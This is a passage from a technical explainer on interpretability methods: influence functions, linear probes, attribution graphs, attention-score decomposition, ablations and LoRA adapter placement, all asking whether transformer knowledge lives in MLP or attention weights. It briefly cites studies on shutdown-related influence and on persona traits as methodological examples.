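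Readers can easily miss that the influence calculation covered only MLP weights. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary for a wider audience, presents the shutdown example and reports that influence is spread about evenly over the network's layers on average, but it doesn't mention this restriction.

### The cost in a very small model

*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* reports that leaving out attention made estimates of training passages' influence less accurate. The researchers trained a model with 1.18 million MLP parameters and 0.39 million attention parameters on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. For each of ten test passages, they ranked 500 training passages by influence and compared the ranking with one from a slower method called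 conjugate gradient. The average rank correlation, where 1 would mean identical rankings, fell from 0.612 with attention included to 0.523 without it.

This is a noticeable drop, but MLP-only EK-FAC still did as well as LiSSA, an older method that scored 0.518, and it took under three seconds per test passage instead of 75 minutes. The paper concludes that using only MLP weights is a reasonable compromise for large models. Leaving out the attention weights saved only a modest amount of time, though, because the preparation took over an hour and became only 2 percent faster.

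The paper's figure of 14.5 percent for attention's share of the influence may not be a separate measurement. The correlation fell from 0.612 by 0.089, or 14.5 percent, so the figure may just be the relative loss of accuracy. If so, it doesn't measure attention's share of the influence and can't support the claim that an MLP weight has about twice as much influence as an attention weight.

Generalising from this experiment is risky. The model is about 33,000 times smaller than the largest one in the Anthropic study, there were only ten test passages, and ordinary text includes hardly any refusals or persona traits. Attention's contribution could also change with model size, since matches were mostly based on shared words in the smaller Anthropic models but on themes in the largest.

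### Adding more weights can make things worse

In *Select or Project?*, Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared individual weight matrices in a model with 1.2 billion parameters, using 988 pairs of prompts and answers from its fine-tuning data. Their method chose the candidate pair whose gradient pointed most nearly in the same direction as the query's, without correcting for curvature. In one test, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased each pair, and the method had to pick out the original from five candidates with similar wording. In a harder test, the model wrote its own answer to the paraphrased prompt.

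| Gradient used | Accuracy, paraphrased pairs | Accuracy, model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| MLP gate projection | 0.992 | 0.256 |
| MLP up projection | 0.991 | 0.247 |
| MLP output projection | 0.993 | 0.235 |
| Attention query projection | 0.976 | 0.255 |
| Attention output projection | 0.992 | 0.245 |
| Attention key projection | 0.916 | 0.208 |
| Attention value projection | 0.980 | 0.198 |
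| Embeddings | 0.993 | 0.231 |
| Full gradient | 0.993 | 0.218 |

The figures for attention and MLP matrices are averages over the model's 16 layers, and guessing would score 0.20. The paraphrase test was too easy to show differences between most of the matrices. On the model's own answers, the full gradient scored barely above guessing, and with 988 examples the difference could be chance. Every MLP matrix scored higher than the full gradient. This is the best argument here for restricting the score to MLP weights, since leaving out terms can also remove noise.

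However, the results don't support restricting the analysis to MLPs in particular. Attention's query projection did as well as the best MLP matrix, and its output projection was close behind. Only the key and value projections did worse than the full gradient. Hinterleitner and colleagues got the highest accuracy, about 0.36, by adding matrices one at a time and keeping whichever improved accuracy most. But they chose and tested the matrices on the same task, so some of that gain may be overfitting.

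The missing curvature correction may also explain much of the failure. In the Penn Treebank experiment, a plain product of gradients reached a correlation of 0.219, compared with 0.612 for EK-FAC. In the harder test, the original pair may also not be what most influenced the model's new answer, so a method could rank the true influences correctly and still fail. The full gradient's poor score is therefore weak evidence against including attention in a method that corrects for curvature.

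### A comparison that leaves out MLPs

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, argue that middle attention layers are better for estimating influence than the embeddings, which earlier work had recommended. They fine-tuned their models with LoRA adapters on the query and value projections, and compared four groups of these adapters with the embeddings and the final classification head. No group contained MLP weights, so the study leaves out MLPs instead of attention and can't show which of the two is better for estimating influence.

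The restriction is easier to defend in their case because fine-tuning never changed the MLP weights, so the mislabelled examples they were looking for can't have had any effect through them. In the Anthropic study, pretraining did change the attention weights, and leaving them out removed real effects. A sensible minimum is to score all the weights that training could change, or to show that a smaller set gives much the same ranking.

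To test how well influence scores find bad training data, Vitel and Chhabra flipped 20 percent of the labels in most of their language-understanding datasets, removed the 30 percent of examples with the lowest scores and trained again. In Mistral-7B, scores from early and middle layer groups usually worked best. The best groups gave 10 to 15 percent higher accuracy than the worst, which was usually the classification head. In Llama-3.2-1B, no combination of method and layers beat removing examples at random.

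Within the attention layers, one part of the value projection's adapter was best at finding mislabelled examples, but the value projection scored lowest of all in Hinterleitner and colleagues' harder test. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies differ in almost everything else, including the task, but they suggest that no fixed list of matrices will suit every question.

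Vitel and Chhabra also tried alternatives to averaging the scores from different layers, because a few large terms can dominate an average and opposite terms can cancel. In one alternative, each layer votes for the examples it ranks lowest. Voting often found bad data more effectively than averaging, especially in Mistral-7B. When a score that includes attention performs poorly, the cause might therefore be how it combines the terms rather than the attention terms themselves.

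### Has anyone tested this on refusal or persona traits?

No published study seems to compare MLP-only and full influence scores on queries about refusal or persona traits. The closest work, *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), traces "evil" and sycophantic behaviour to fine-tuning data, but its main comparisons are between attribution methods, not between MLP and attention weights.

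An ordinary influence query is about one particular completion, so it can pick up passages that merely share its wording. Kowal and colleagues replaced the log-probability of the completion with the strength of a trait inside the model. If v is a direction that represents the trait in layer ℓ, and a is that layer's activation on a test text, the query becomes

f(θ) = v · a(θ)

The rest of the influence formula stays the same. Since *a* depends only on the weights up to layer ℓ, attention and MLP weights above that layer contribute nothing to the score.

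They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful material such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They then ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones and trained again. This weakened the trait in every setting, and the new query worked better than the ordinary one. Training on just the top 10 to 20 percent could make a model more "evil" than training on the whole dataset. With insecure code, the full dataset gave an "evil" score of about 1 out of 100, and the selected examples scored around ten times higher.

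They also tested shortcuts that need no weight gradients. The simplest takes the dot product of v with the model's activations on each training example. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method. This shortcut doesn't require choosing which weights to include, because attention and MLP layers both contribute to the activations it uses. But it sometimes failed completely when the training data looked very different from the trait, as with wrong answers to maths problems.

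The retraining design could also test the MLP-only restriction. Researchers could fine-tune a model with both attention and MLP weights trainable, then rank the training examples separately by their MLP terms, their attention terms and the sum of the two. They could then remove the same number of examples according to each ranking, retrain, and measure how often the model refuses harmful requests or shows the trait. They should use both ordinary and trait-based queries, since the rankings from the two correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 in three of the four datasets.

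Until someone runs such a test, the conclusions about shutdown and role-play apply to influence through MLP weights. They may well hold for the whole model, because a passage that teaches a behaviour probably changes both kinds of layer. But if that is why MLP-only scores work, their success would show only that MLP gradients are enough to find the right passages, and attention could still store much of the behaviour.

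## What do probes and circuit diagrams miss when they read only MLP activations?

Probes and circuit diagrams that read only MLP activations can miss where information came from. Attention writes to the residual stream before the MLP reads it, so a probe may find information in an MLP's output that came from attention. Circuit diagrams trace connections between positions, but those made with the method Anthropic introduced in 2025 don't explain why each attention head attended where it did.

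### A successful probe doesn't reveal the source

Suppose the residual stream at the last token starts as (0, 1) for every prompt. An attention head reads the earlier tokens and adds (2, 0) if the prompt is in French or (−2, 0) if it is in English. The MLP receives the sum y and has two neurons, ReLU(y₁ + y₂) and ReLU(y₂ − y₁). Its output matrix leaves their values unchanged. Our probe subtracts the second output from the first.

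| Text | MLP input | MLP output | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | 3 |
| English | (−2, 1) | (0, 3) | −3 |
| Either, with the head removed | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |

The probe identifies the language perfectly, but the MLP does not detect it. The first entry of the MLP's input already encodes the language, and without the attention head, the MLP's output is the same for both languages.

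One check is to train a second probe on the MLP's input. If only the probe on the output works, the MLP has at least made the information easier to read. Suppose the input contains two numbers, s and t, each either 1 or −1, and we want to know whether they match. No linear probe can tell from s and t alone. But ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) is 2 when they match and 0 when they don't, so a linear probe on these two neurons can detect a match.

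Attention can make this comparison too. If a head's query is s and its key is t, their product is 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. The head attends more strongly to a matching token and can write a marker that every later MLP receives. A probe on one of those MLPs would detect the match even though attention made the comparison.

Gao and colleagues' hallucination probe outperformed a probe that used random MLP neurons. This shows that the neurons they selected are informative, but not whether the MLPs produced the information or received it. Probes for harmfulness or persona traits in MLP activations have the same limitation.

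### Replacing MLPs with readable features

To find out how a model arrived at an activation, researchers need to trace it back through earlier layers. Individual neurons are hard to use for this because many respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder is a wider substitute for an MLP, trained to produce the same output from the same input while using only a few of its units at a time. People can often interpret these units, called features.

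Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the stream entering layer ℓ, the features and the reconstructed MLP output are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ),  ŷ_ℓ = Σ(k ≤ ℓ) W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ_ℓ and the real MLP output, plus a penalty for using many features.

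The transcoder is a far from perfect substitute for the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder for that model and left attention running as usual. The most likely next token stayed the same for half of the test prompts, which they had chosen from prompts that the original model gets right but without high confidence.

To explain a prompt, researchers build a separate "local" model for it. This model adds the transcoder's errors as fixed terms and freezes the attention patterns (the weights Aᵢⱼ) and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. Its output then matches the original model's exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this match isn't evidence that the features are right, because the error terms absorb everything the transcoder fails to capture.

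With these parts frozen, each feature's input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. An attribution graph draws each contribution as an edge. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes from s to t, including those through attention heads. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. With their default settings, this removes about nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains.

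Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it continued with "DAG". Their graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for the first letters of these words, and from there to the answer. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph can't show.

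### Tracing a probe's score

Attribution graphs are usually used to explain why a model favoured a particular next token, but they can also explain a probe's score. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, did this for probes that read toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness from the residual stream. For each prompt, they made one graph for the probe's score and another for the next token, then removed the features that appeared in only one of them.

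In Gemma-2-2B, the toxicity probe's average score was 102.5. Removing the features found only in the probe's graph lowered the score to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the features found only in the token's graph changed the next token every time but barely changed the score, which fell to 101.8. So a model can represent the toxicity of a quotation without using most of that representation to choose its next token.

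Palit and colleagues conclude that the two sets of features are largely separate, but their data only partly support this. Removing the features that the graphs shared lowered the toxicity score even further, to 36.5, and changed 38 percent of the next tokens. The separation was also weaker for truthfulness. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features specific to the truthfulness probe had almost no effect on its score.

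Two features in the first layer carried most of the toxicity signal. One responds to insults about people's intelligence, and the other to strong swear words and slurs. This is a plausible account of how the model recognises toxic words. However, if the probe reads the residual stream at a token after the toxic word, attention must have carried the signal there. The graph includes this transfer but doesn't show why a head attended to that word.

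### What a frozen attention pattern hides

Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which the attention patterns weren't the interesting part of the computation. They acknowledge that in many other cases, failing to explain the attention patterns makes their graphs "essentially useless".

In their simplest example, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic model they studied, predicts "Sally". The graph correctly attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the main step, in which the model uses attention to find the word that followed "Aunt" last time.

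Some invented numbers show how this can mislead. Suppose the "Sally" feature has an activation of 3, an attention head puts 0.9 of its attention on the "Sally" token, and the rest of the path to the answer multiplies the signal by 2. The feature then contributes 3 × 0.9 × 2 = 5.4. If we remove the information that "Aunt" came before "Sally", the head's attention in the real model might fall to 0.1 and the contribution to 0.6. The graph treats the 0.9 as a constant, so the contribution stays at 5.4 and the earlier "Aunt" seems irrelevant.

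The second example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that responds to text following "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

Better MLP features wouldn't solve this. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds attribution graphs directly from MLP neurons and finds neurons that respond to apology and distress in Gemma 3 27B. Whether neurons or transcoders give better graphs depends on the type of transcoder, but both cover only the MLPs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) still freezes attention patterns, and notes that its measured effects leave out any influence features have on those patterns.

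### Explaining where a head attends

Four months after the original paper, Anthropic researchers published a way to fill this gap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from a head's attention score before softmax. If x is the stream at the position that attends and z is the stream at the position it might attend to, the score is

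score = xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K z

Write x as a sum of features aᵢuᵢ and z as a sum of features bⱼvⱼ, where a and b are activations and u and v are directions. Leaving aside the error and bias terms, multiplying out gives one term for each pair:

score = Σ(i, j) aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K vⱼ)

The largest terms show which features most influenced where the head attended. The method also calculates each head's contribution to each edge of the graph, so researchers know which heads to examine.

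Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders because the number of possible routes through attention heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. The autoencoders rewrite the residual stream at every layer as a sum of a few features, and effects are traced from one layer to the next. The drawback is that effects passing through an MLP are no longer linear, so the explanation may hold only for the prompt being studied.

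For "Aunt Sally", the relevant heads combined a search for any name with a search for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from "Sally" only in the calculation of these heads' scores, the model began to predict other aunts' names. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. The researchers couldn't trace that feature back much further, because error terms obscured its inputs from other tokens.

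The method changed the explanation most clearly for a question about whether a banana is yellow. Haiku answers "Yes", or "No" if the question says red instead. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the one in the question, as they had expected.

Researchers found two sets of attention heads that attend from the colour to "banana". Yellow and banana features together raise the attention scores of one set, the concordance heads, and lower those of the other, the discordance heads. Red and banana features do the reverse. The concordance heads then signal that the property is plausible, and the discordance heads signal that something is wrong. Nearly the same "banana" features fed into both answers, so the original kind of graph couldn't explain why the answers differed.

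To test this explanation, Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

This makes attention responsible for the comparison, but it doesn't show that attention weights store the fact that bananas are yellow. Early MLPs might already have added "yellow" to the vector for "banana", as in the first step of recall that Geva and colleagues described. The eigenvalues of W_Qᵀ W_K tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads, as expected if the heads compare vectors for general similarity. In that case, the knowledge about bananas could be in the vectors.

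The method explains a head's attention scores, but softmax makes the attention each token receives depend on the other tokens' scores too. A head may therefore attend to one token mainly because the others scored low. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the other tokens' scores, but have no automatic way to find which of those tokens matter.

### Taking attention apart in 2026

Kamath and colleagues need a trained set of features to explain an attention score. The method in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) doesn't, but researchers using it have to decide in advance what to look for. Lee and colleagues gave Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B prompts describing objects in labelled boxes, then asked which box held the jam. An attention head could find the right box by the object's place in the list or by the word "jam".

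Researchers looked for the directions that attention heads use to match boxes by properties such as position in the list or the identity of the object. For each property, they averaged the products q kᵀ of queries and keys for boxes that match in that property, and subtracted the average for boxes that don't. The difference isolates the directions in which a match raises the attention score. In the heads they studied, position took up two or three directions and object identity took up nine or ten.

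Swapping either the position or the identity information between two boxes moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random directions had almost no effect. Because the attention score is linear in the query, it can also be split into a part due to position, a part due to identity and a remainder that neither explains.

Explaining attention heads one at a time may be the wrong approach if several of them perform a function together. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by decomposing weight matrices instead of activations, using the same method for attention and MLPs. Each matrix is written as a sum of parts, each the product of two vectors. Training favours parts of which only a few are needed on any input. It also favours parts that can be removed in any combination when they aren't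 needed, even a combination chosen to do as much damage as possible.

The researchers applied this method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. In its second attention layer (layer 1), most of the query and key parts extended over all the heads. One head looked like a typical "previous token head", which mostly attends to the token just before the current one. But when the researchers removed a single part of the query matrix, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. A study that attributed this behaviour to one head would have missed most of the other heads involved. Because the method works on the weights themselves, it bears more directly on questions about storage than a graph of activations does, but nobody has yet used it on a model the size of Haiku.

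Others put attention features into the graph as nodes. An update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes some early progress in imitating an attention layer with many simpler heads. A team at Fudan University has since built graphs for Qwen3-1.7B with both transcoder and attention features. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, users can select an attention feature and see which pairs of features made it attend to a given token.

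Another approach is to simplify the model instead of improving the explanation. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. The resulting graphs needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than those of ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90 percent of the attribution between features. The explanation then applies to the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

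### Knocking out both kinds of layer

A circuit diagram shows how information travels on one prompt. To compare the overall importance of MLPs and attention for factual answers, researchers can remove each in turn and then both together. Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, did this as a check on a method that otherwise uses only MLPs. They took trivia questions that a model answers correctly and set the outputs of seven neighbouring layers to zero. Their factual signal is the resulting drop in the log-probability of the right answer:

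Δ = log P_original(answer) − log P_ablated(answer)

They also measured how much more the knockout affected factual tokens, such as names and numbers, than function words such as "the".

| Outputs set to zero | Factual signal | Gap between factual and function tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 9.588 | 9.851 |
| Attention | 3.859 | 7.055 |
| MLP and attention | 8.437 | 9.815 |

If the logarithms are natural, removing the MLPs made the right answer about 15,000 times less likely, compared with about 47 times for removing attention. Attention came closer to the MLPs in distinguishing factual tokens from function words, where its gap was 72 percent as large as theirs.

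If the two effects added up, removing both would have given a signal of 13.447. The actual figure is lower than when only the MLPs are removed. Ryu and colleagues say the effects are "not simply additive" and leave the reasons for future work.

Part of the explanation may be that attention and MLP layers work in sequence. If attention brings the subject to a position and an MLP there looks up the answer, removing either one loses the answer, and removing the other as well makes little further difference. If instead either one could supply the answer alone, the model would lose it only when both were removed. In both cases, an experiment that removes only MLPs can't show what attention contributes.

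A sequence doesn't explain why removing both attention and the MLPs did less damage than removing the MLPs alone. Without the MLPs, attention may work on incomplete vectors and write misleading results into the stream. Setting both outputs to zero effectively skips the seven layers, so later layers receive an older but undamaged vector. If this explanation is right, some of the 9.588 would reflect disruption from the knockout rather than lost facts.

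Because of the interaction, the MLPs' share of the effect also depends on the order of removal. If we remove the MLPs first, they account for 9.588, or 114 percent of the joint effect of 8.437, and attention's contribution is negative. If we remove attention first, it accounts for 3.859, and removing the MLPs adds only 4.578, or 54 percent of the total. Averaging the two orders, as the Shapley value in game theory does, gives the MLPs 84 percent. Their share is larger than attention's in both orders, so the experiment supports the claim that they matter more for these answers, but not any particular percentage. Published splits that add up to 100 percent, like the 58.4 to 41.6 in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, can hide such an interaction.

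### When MLP activations are enough

Reading only MLP activations is harmless when the aim is to predict something and the result is tested on new examples. To reduce hallucinations, Ryu and colleagues used their MLP signal, which spikes more often on made-up tokens than on others. They trained a small network to estimate the signal and steered the model away from words with unusually high values. This raised a score for factual accuracy in longer texts from 47.1 to 67.2 in Llama 3.1 8B, but by less than one point in the other two models. These results would be just as useful if attention had produced everything the signal depends on.

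Reading only MLPs is also reasonable when asking what a particular MLP feature writes for a given input, or which of several MLP layers responds most strongly. It becomes a problem when someone concludes that the MLP is the source of the information, or wants to know how the model selected among several things in the prompt. In the banana example, someone reading only MLPs would have found the features for a correct or false statement but missed the attention heads that distinguished the two.

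Researchers can test whether freezing attention patterns matters by making the same change to a feature twice, once with the patterns held fixed and once with attention free to respond. Any difference between the results comes from changes in where the heads attend. Kamath and colleagues saw a large difference on the "Aunt Sally" prompt. With the other heads' patterns frozen, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect, probably because heads in later layers otherwise compensate.

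## What does the best place for an adapter say about where things are stored?

The best place for an adapter shows where a model can easily learn something new, but it's only weak evidence about where the model had already stored anything. An adapter stores what it learns in its own weights, wherever researchers attach it. Most comparisons in ordinary transformers favour MLP layers, but part of that advantage appears even in a model with random weights, which has no stored knowledge.

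### How LoRA works

Ordinary fine-tuning updates every weight in a model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each original matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + γBA

If W has d_in inputs and d_out outputs, then A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. The scaling factor γ is fixed and training changes only A and B, so adapting W takes r(d_in + d_out) parameters. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. With rank r = 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b, and the adapter adds γ(a · x)b to the output. For every input x, this is a multiple of the same vector b, scaled by how far x points in the direction of a.

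A rank-16 adapter for an MLP output matrix in Llama 3.1 8B has 294,912 parameters, about 0.5% of the number in the matrix itself. At equal rank, adapters on all of this model's MLP matrices have about twice as many parameters as adapters on all its attention matrices, so comparing the two fairly requires correcting for the number of parameters.

The original 2021 LoRA paper recommended adapting only the attention matrices, and many later papers did the same. People fine-tuning models therefore often changed only attention weights, while researchers editing facts changed only MLP weights. *PLoP* (Hayou, Ghosh and Yu, 2025) describes the confusion that followed about where to put adapters. Another team found that MLP adapters worked better in some models, and LoRA's inventors later wrote that the best placement depends on the model and the task.

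### Attention adapters do worse at equal size

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares adapter placements using a learning rate tuned separately for each. In Llama 3.1 8B, attention adapters of rank 256 (0.25 billion parameters) did clearly worse than MLP adapters of rank 128 (0.24 billion). Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters brought no benefit. MLP adapters also beat attention adapters in a mixture-of-experts model and in reinforcement learning on maths problems.

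Hayou and colleagues compared more specific placements. For each type of matrix, they measured the ratio of the output's size on real text to its size on random input of the same size. They then put adapters on the three types with the lowest ratios, which in Qwen3-1.7B were attention's value and output projections and the MLP's output matrix. The table shows accuracy on school maths problems after fine-tuning.

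| Matrices with adapters | Trainable parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All three MLP matrices | 44.0 million | 75.0% |
| Attention query, key and value | 18.4 million | 69.5% |
| Attention value and output, MLP output | 27.5 million | 75.2% |
| The same three, at a higher rank | 43.9 million | 75.4% |
| All matrices | 69.7 million | 73.9% |

The mixed placement did about as well as the MLP placement with fewer parameters. With reinforcement learning instead, the mixed placement reached 75.0 percent with 10.75 million parameters, and the MLP placement reached 73.6 percent with 11.01 million. These differences are small, but they suggest that the distinction between attention and MLP layers may not be the most important one. The attention placement that performed poorly included the query and key projections, which only affect where a head attends, and left out the output projection.

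### Counting memorised bits

Accuracy and training loss reflect new skills and answer formats as well as new information. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured information alone by training adapters on random sequences. Each sequence has 64 tokens drawn from a list of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence 704 bits. A model can predict random tokens better than chance only if it has memorised them.

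If the adapted model gives a sequence x the probability p(x), an ideal compression program using the model's predictions would need ℓ(x) = −log₂ p(x) bits to encode it. The number of memorised bits is

m(x) = max(0, 704 − ℓ(x))

For example, suppose the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/32. Each token then takes 5 bits to encode and the sequence takes 320, so the model has memorised 384 bits. Tan and colleagues added up the memorised bits over the training set, took the largest total across several sizes of training set, and divided it by the number of trainable parameters. The average was below 0.25 bits per sequence on random sequences that the adapters had not been trained on, so the measure works as intended.

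The main test used a frozen model with 2.2 million parameters, pretrained on Wikipedia text. The table shows memorised bits per trainable parameter after different amounts of training.

| Adapter on | Rank | Parameters | 16,000 steps | 64,000 steps | 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 5 | 38,400 | 2.61 | 2.89 | 3.06 |
| Attention and MLP | 3 | 36,864 | 2.42 | 2.76 | 2.99 |
| Attention | 8 | 36,864 | 1.35 | 1.75 | 2.03 |

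For comparison, fine-tuning the whole model stored 3.95 bits per parameter. The attention adapter included the output projection, so its low score can't be due to omitting that projection.

The MLP adapter's lead shrank from 93 percent after 16,000 steps to 51 percent after 256,000. At the end, the attention adapter was still gaining 6 to 7 percent each time the training length doubled, compared with 2 to 4 percent for the MLP adapter. Part of the gap therefore exists because the attention adapter learns more slowly, and longer training might narrow it further.

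In Qwen2.5-0.5B the gap was much larger. An MLP adapter with 415,000 parameters stored 2.27 bits per parameter, and an attention adapter with 406,000 stored 0.53. But these runs lasted only 16,000 steps, and the attention adapter was sensitive to the learning rate. At three times the rate, the MLP adapter stored 2.29 bits per parameter, while the attention adapter had memorised 21 percent of the smaller dataset by step 4,000 but retained none of it by step 8,000. This loss looks more like unstable training than a limit on storage.

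The scoring also makes weak adapters look worse. Before training, Qwen needs 1,068 bits to encode a random sequence because its predictions are fitted to ordinary text. An adapter must reduce that number by 364 bits before it gets any credit for the sequence.

### The same test on a model with random weights

Tan and colleagues also attached adapters to a model whose weights were still random. A rank-16 adapter on both attention and MLPs stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, compared with 2.80 on the pretrained model. The obstacle was the small scale of the random model's output scores, which kept every token's probability below about 2 percent, rather than the lack of features learned in pretraining. With a single added trainable number that multiplies these scores, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random model and 2.96 on the pretrained one.

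They then repeated the comparison of placements on the random model with this fix. After 64,000 steps, the attention adapter stored 2.30 bits per parameter, 31 percent more than on the pretrained model. The MLP adapter gained at most 7 percent, so its lead over the attention adapter fell from 65 percent to about 30 percent. The extra trainable number doesn't explain this, because it changed results on the pretrained model by less than 10 percent.

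A random model has no facts in its MLPs, so the remaining lead of about 30 percent must come from the architecture and how it responds to training. Tan and colleagues point out that an MLP adapter directly changes the vector the model predicts from. An attention adapter acts through averages over earlier positions and through the attention weights.

The rest of the lead depends on pretraining, but not necessarily because pretraining put knowledge in the MLPs. Pretraining also gives the attention heads settled patterns, which a small adapter may have trouble changing. The results also concern small additions to a frozen network. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained whole models on frequently repeated facts, removing the MLPs didn't lower the capacity per parameter.

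### Adapters that memorise documents

Random tokens test capacity cleanly, but people want adapters to hold usable facts. In *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression*, each adapter was trained on questions and answers about one story or patient record, and the model then answered new questions with less and less of the document in its prompt. The gap between MLP and attention adapters was modest, as described earlier. With the document removed, MLP adapters scored 0.207 on the stories and 0.231 on the patient records, while adapters covering both kinds of layer scored 0.208 and 0.221.

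The paper takes attention's weaker results as a sign that the adapters serve mainly as factual memory stored in the MLP. But an adapter attached to the MLP necessarily stores what it learns there, so the result doesn't show where the original model keeps its facts. The comparison may also have favoured MLPs because their adapters were larger. The paper says that adapting both kinds of layer together gives more capacity, which suggests that it used the same rank throughout. If so, attention adapters in Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models tested, would have had only about half as many parameters as MLP adapters.

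The form of the training data mattered more than placement. Without the document, adapters trained on questions and answers scored about 0.19 to 0.26, while those trained on the raw text did little better than no adapter. An adapter can therefore hold information and still score badly because the model can't retrieve it when asked a question. A low score for attention adapters might have the same cause.

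Even matching the number of parameters doesn't make a comparison completely neutral, because researchers usually match them by giving the attention adapter a higher rank. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, trained adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 on invented phone numbers and false facts. Higher ranks held more in total, but low ranks held the most per parameter. Tan and colleagues found the opposite between ranks 1 and 16, where storage rose from 2.39 to 3.40 bits per parameter. Both results could be right if storage per parameter rises up to a fairly low rank and then falls. In that case, the extra rank would have helped attention in Tan and colleagues' tests and may have hurt it in Thinking Machines Lab's.

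### Hybrid models can favour attention

The preference for MLPs doesn't hold in every architecture. Hybrid models combine attention with recurrent components, which pass a running summary of the text from token to token. In *Where Should LoRA Go?*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) tested two small hybrids. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, 18 of the 24 layers are recurrent and 6 use ordinary attention. In Falcon-H1-0.5B, every block has an attention branch and a recurrent branch side by side. They trained rank-16 adapters on 2,000 maths problems or 2,000 coding examples, then tested the models on maths.

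| Model | Adapter on | Parameters | Accuracy after maths training | Accuracy after code training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (29.7% before) | Attention | 1.08 million | 39.8% | 18.4% |
| | MLP | 5.31 million | 38.3% | 20.3% |
| | All components | 10.82 million | 37.5% | 7.8% |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B (38.3% before) | Attention | 2.21 million | 55.5% | 39.1% |
| | MLP | 5.31 million | 50.8% | 32.0% |
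| | All components | 11.47 million | 50.4% | 35.9% |

Attention adapters gave the best results after maths training in both models and used the fewest parameters. In Qwen, their 1.5-point lead over MLP adapters is too small to mean much, since it amounts to two to four questions on a test of this size. The lead in Falcon is more convincing, though each result comes from a single training run.

Attention adapters usually did less damage than MLP adapters to skills outside the training task. After training on general conversation, Qwen's maths accuracy was 25.8 percent with attention adapters and 14.5 percent with MLP adapters. The exception was code training, after which Qwen kept slightly more of its maths ability with MLP adapters.

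Size could explain some of this, since the attention adapters were much smaller and so had less capacity to change the model. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2025) found a similar trade-off, in which LoRA learned less about programming and maths than full fine-tuning did but preserved more of the model's other abilities. Borobia and colleagues did not compare adapters with equal numbers of parameters.

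The best place for an adapter was also not the component that the models depended on most. In earlier work by the same team, removing the recurrent components made the models' perplexity, a measure of prediction error, more than 35,000 times worse, while removing attention made it about 82 times worse. Yet the recurrent components were one of the worst places to adapt Qwen. When Borobia and colleagues adapted only those components, Qwen's maths accuracy after maths training fell to 14.8 percent, half of what it had been before.

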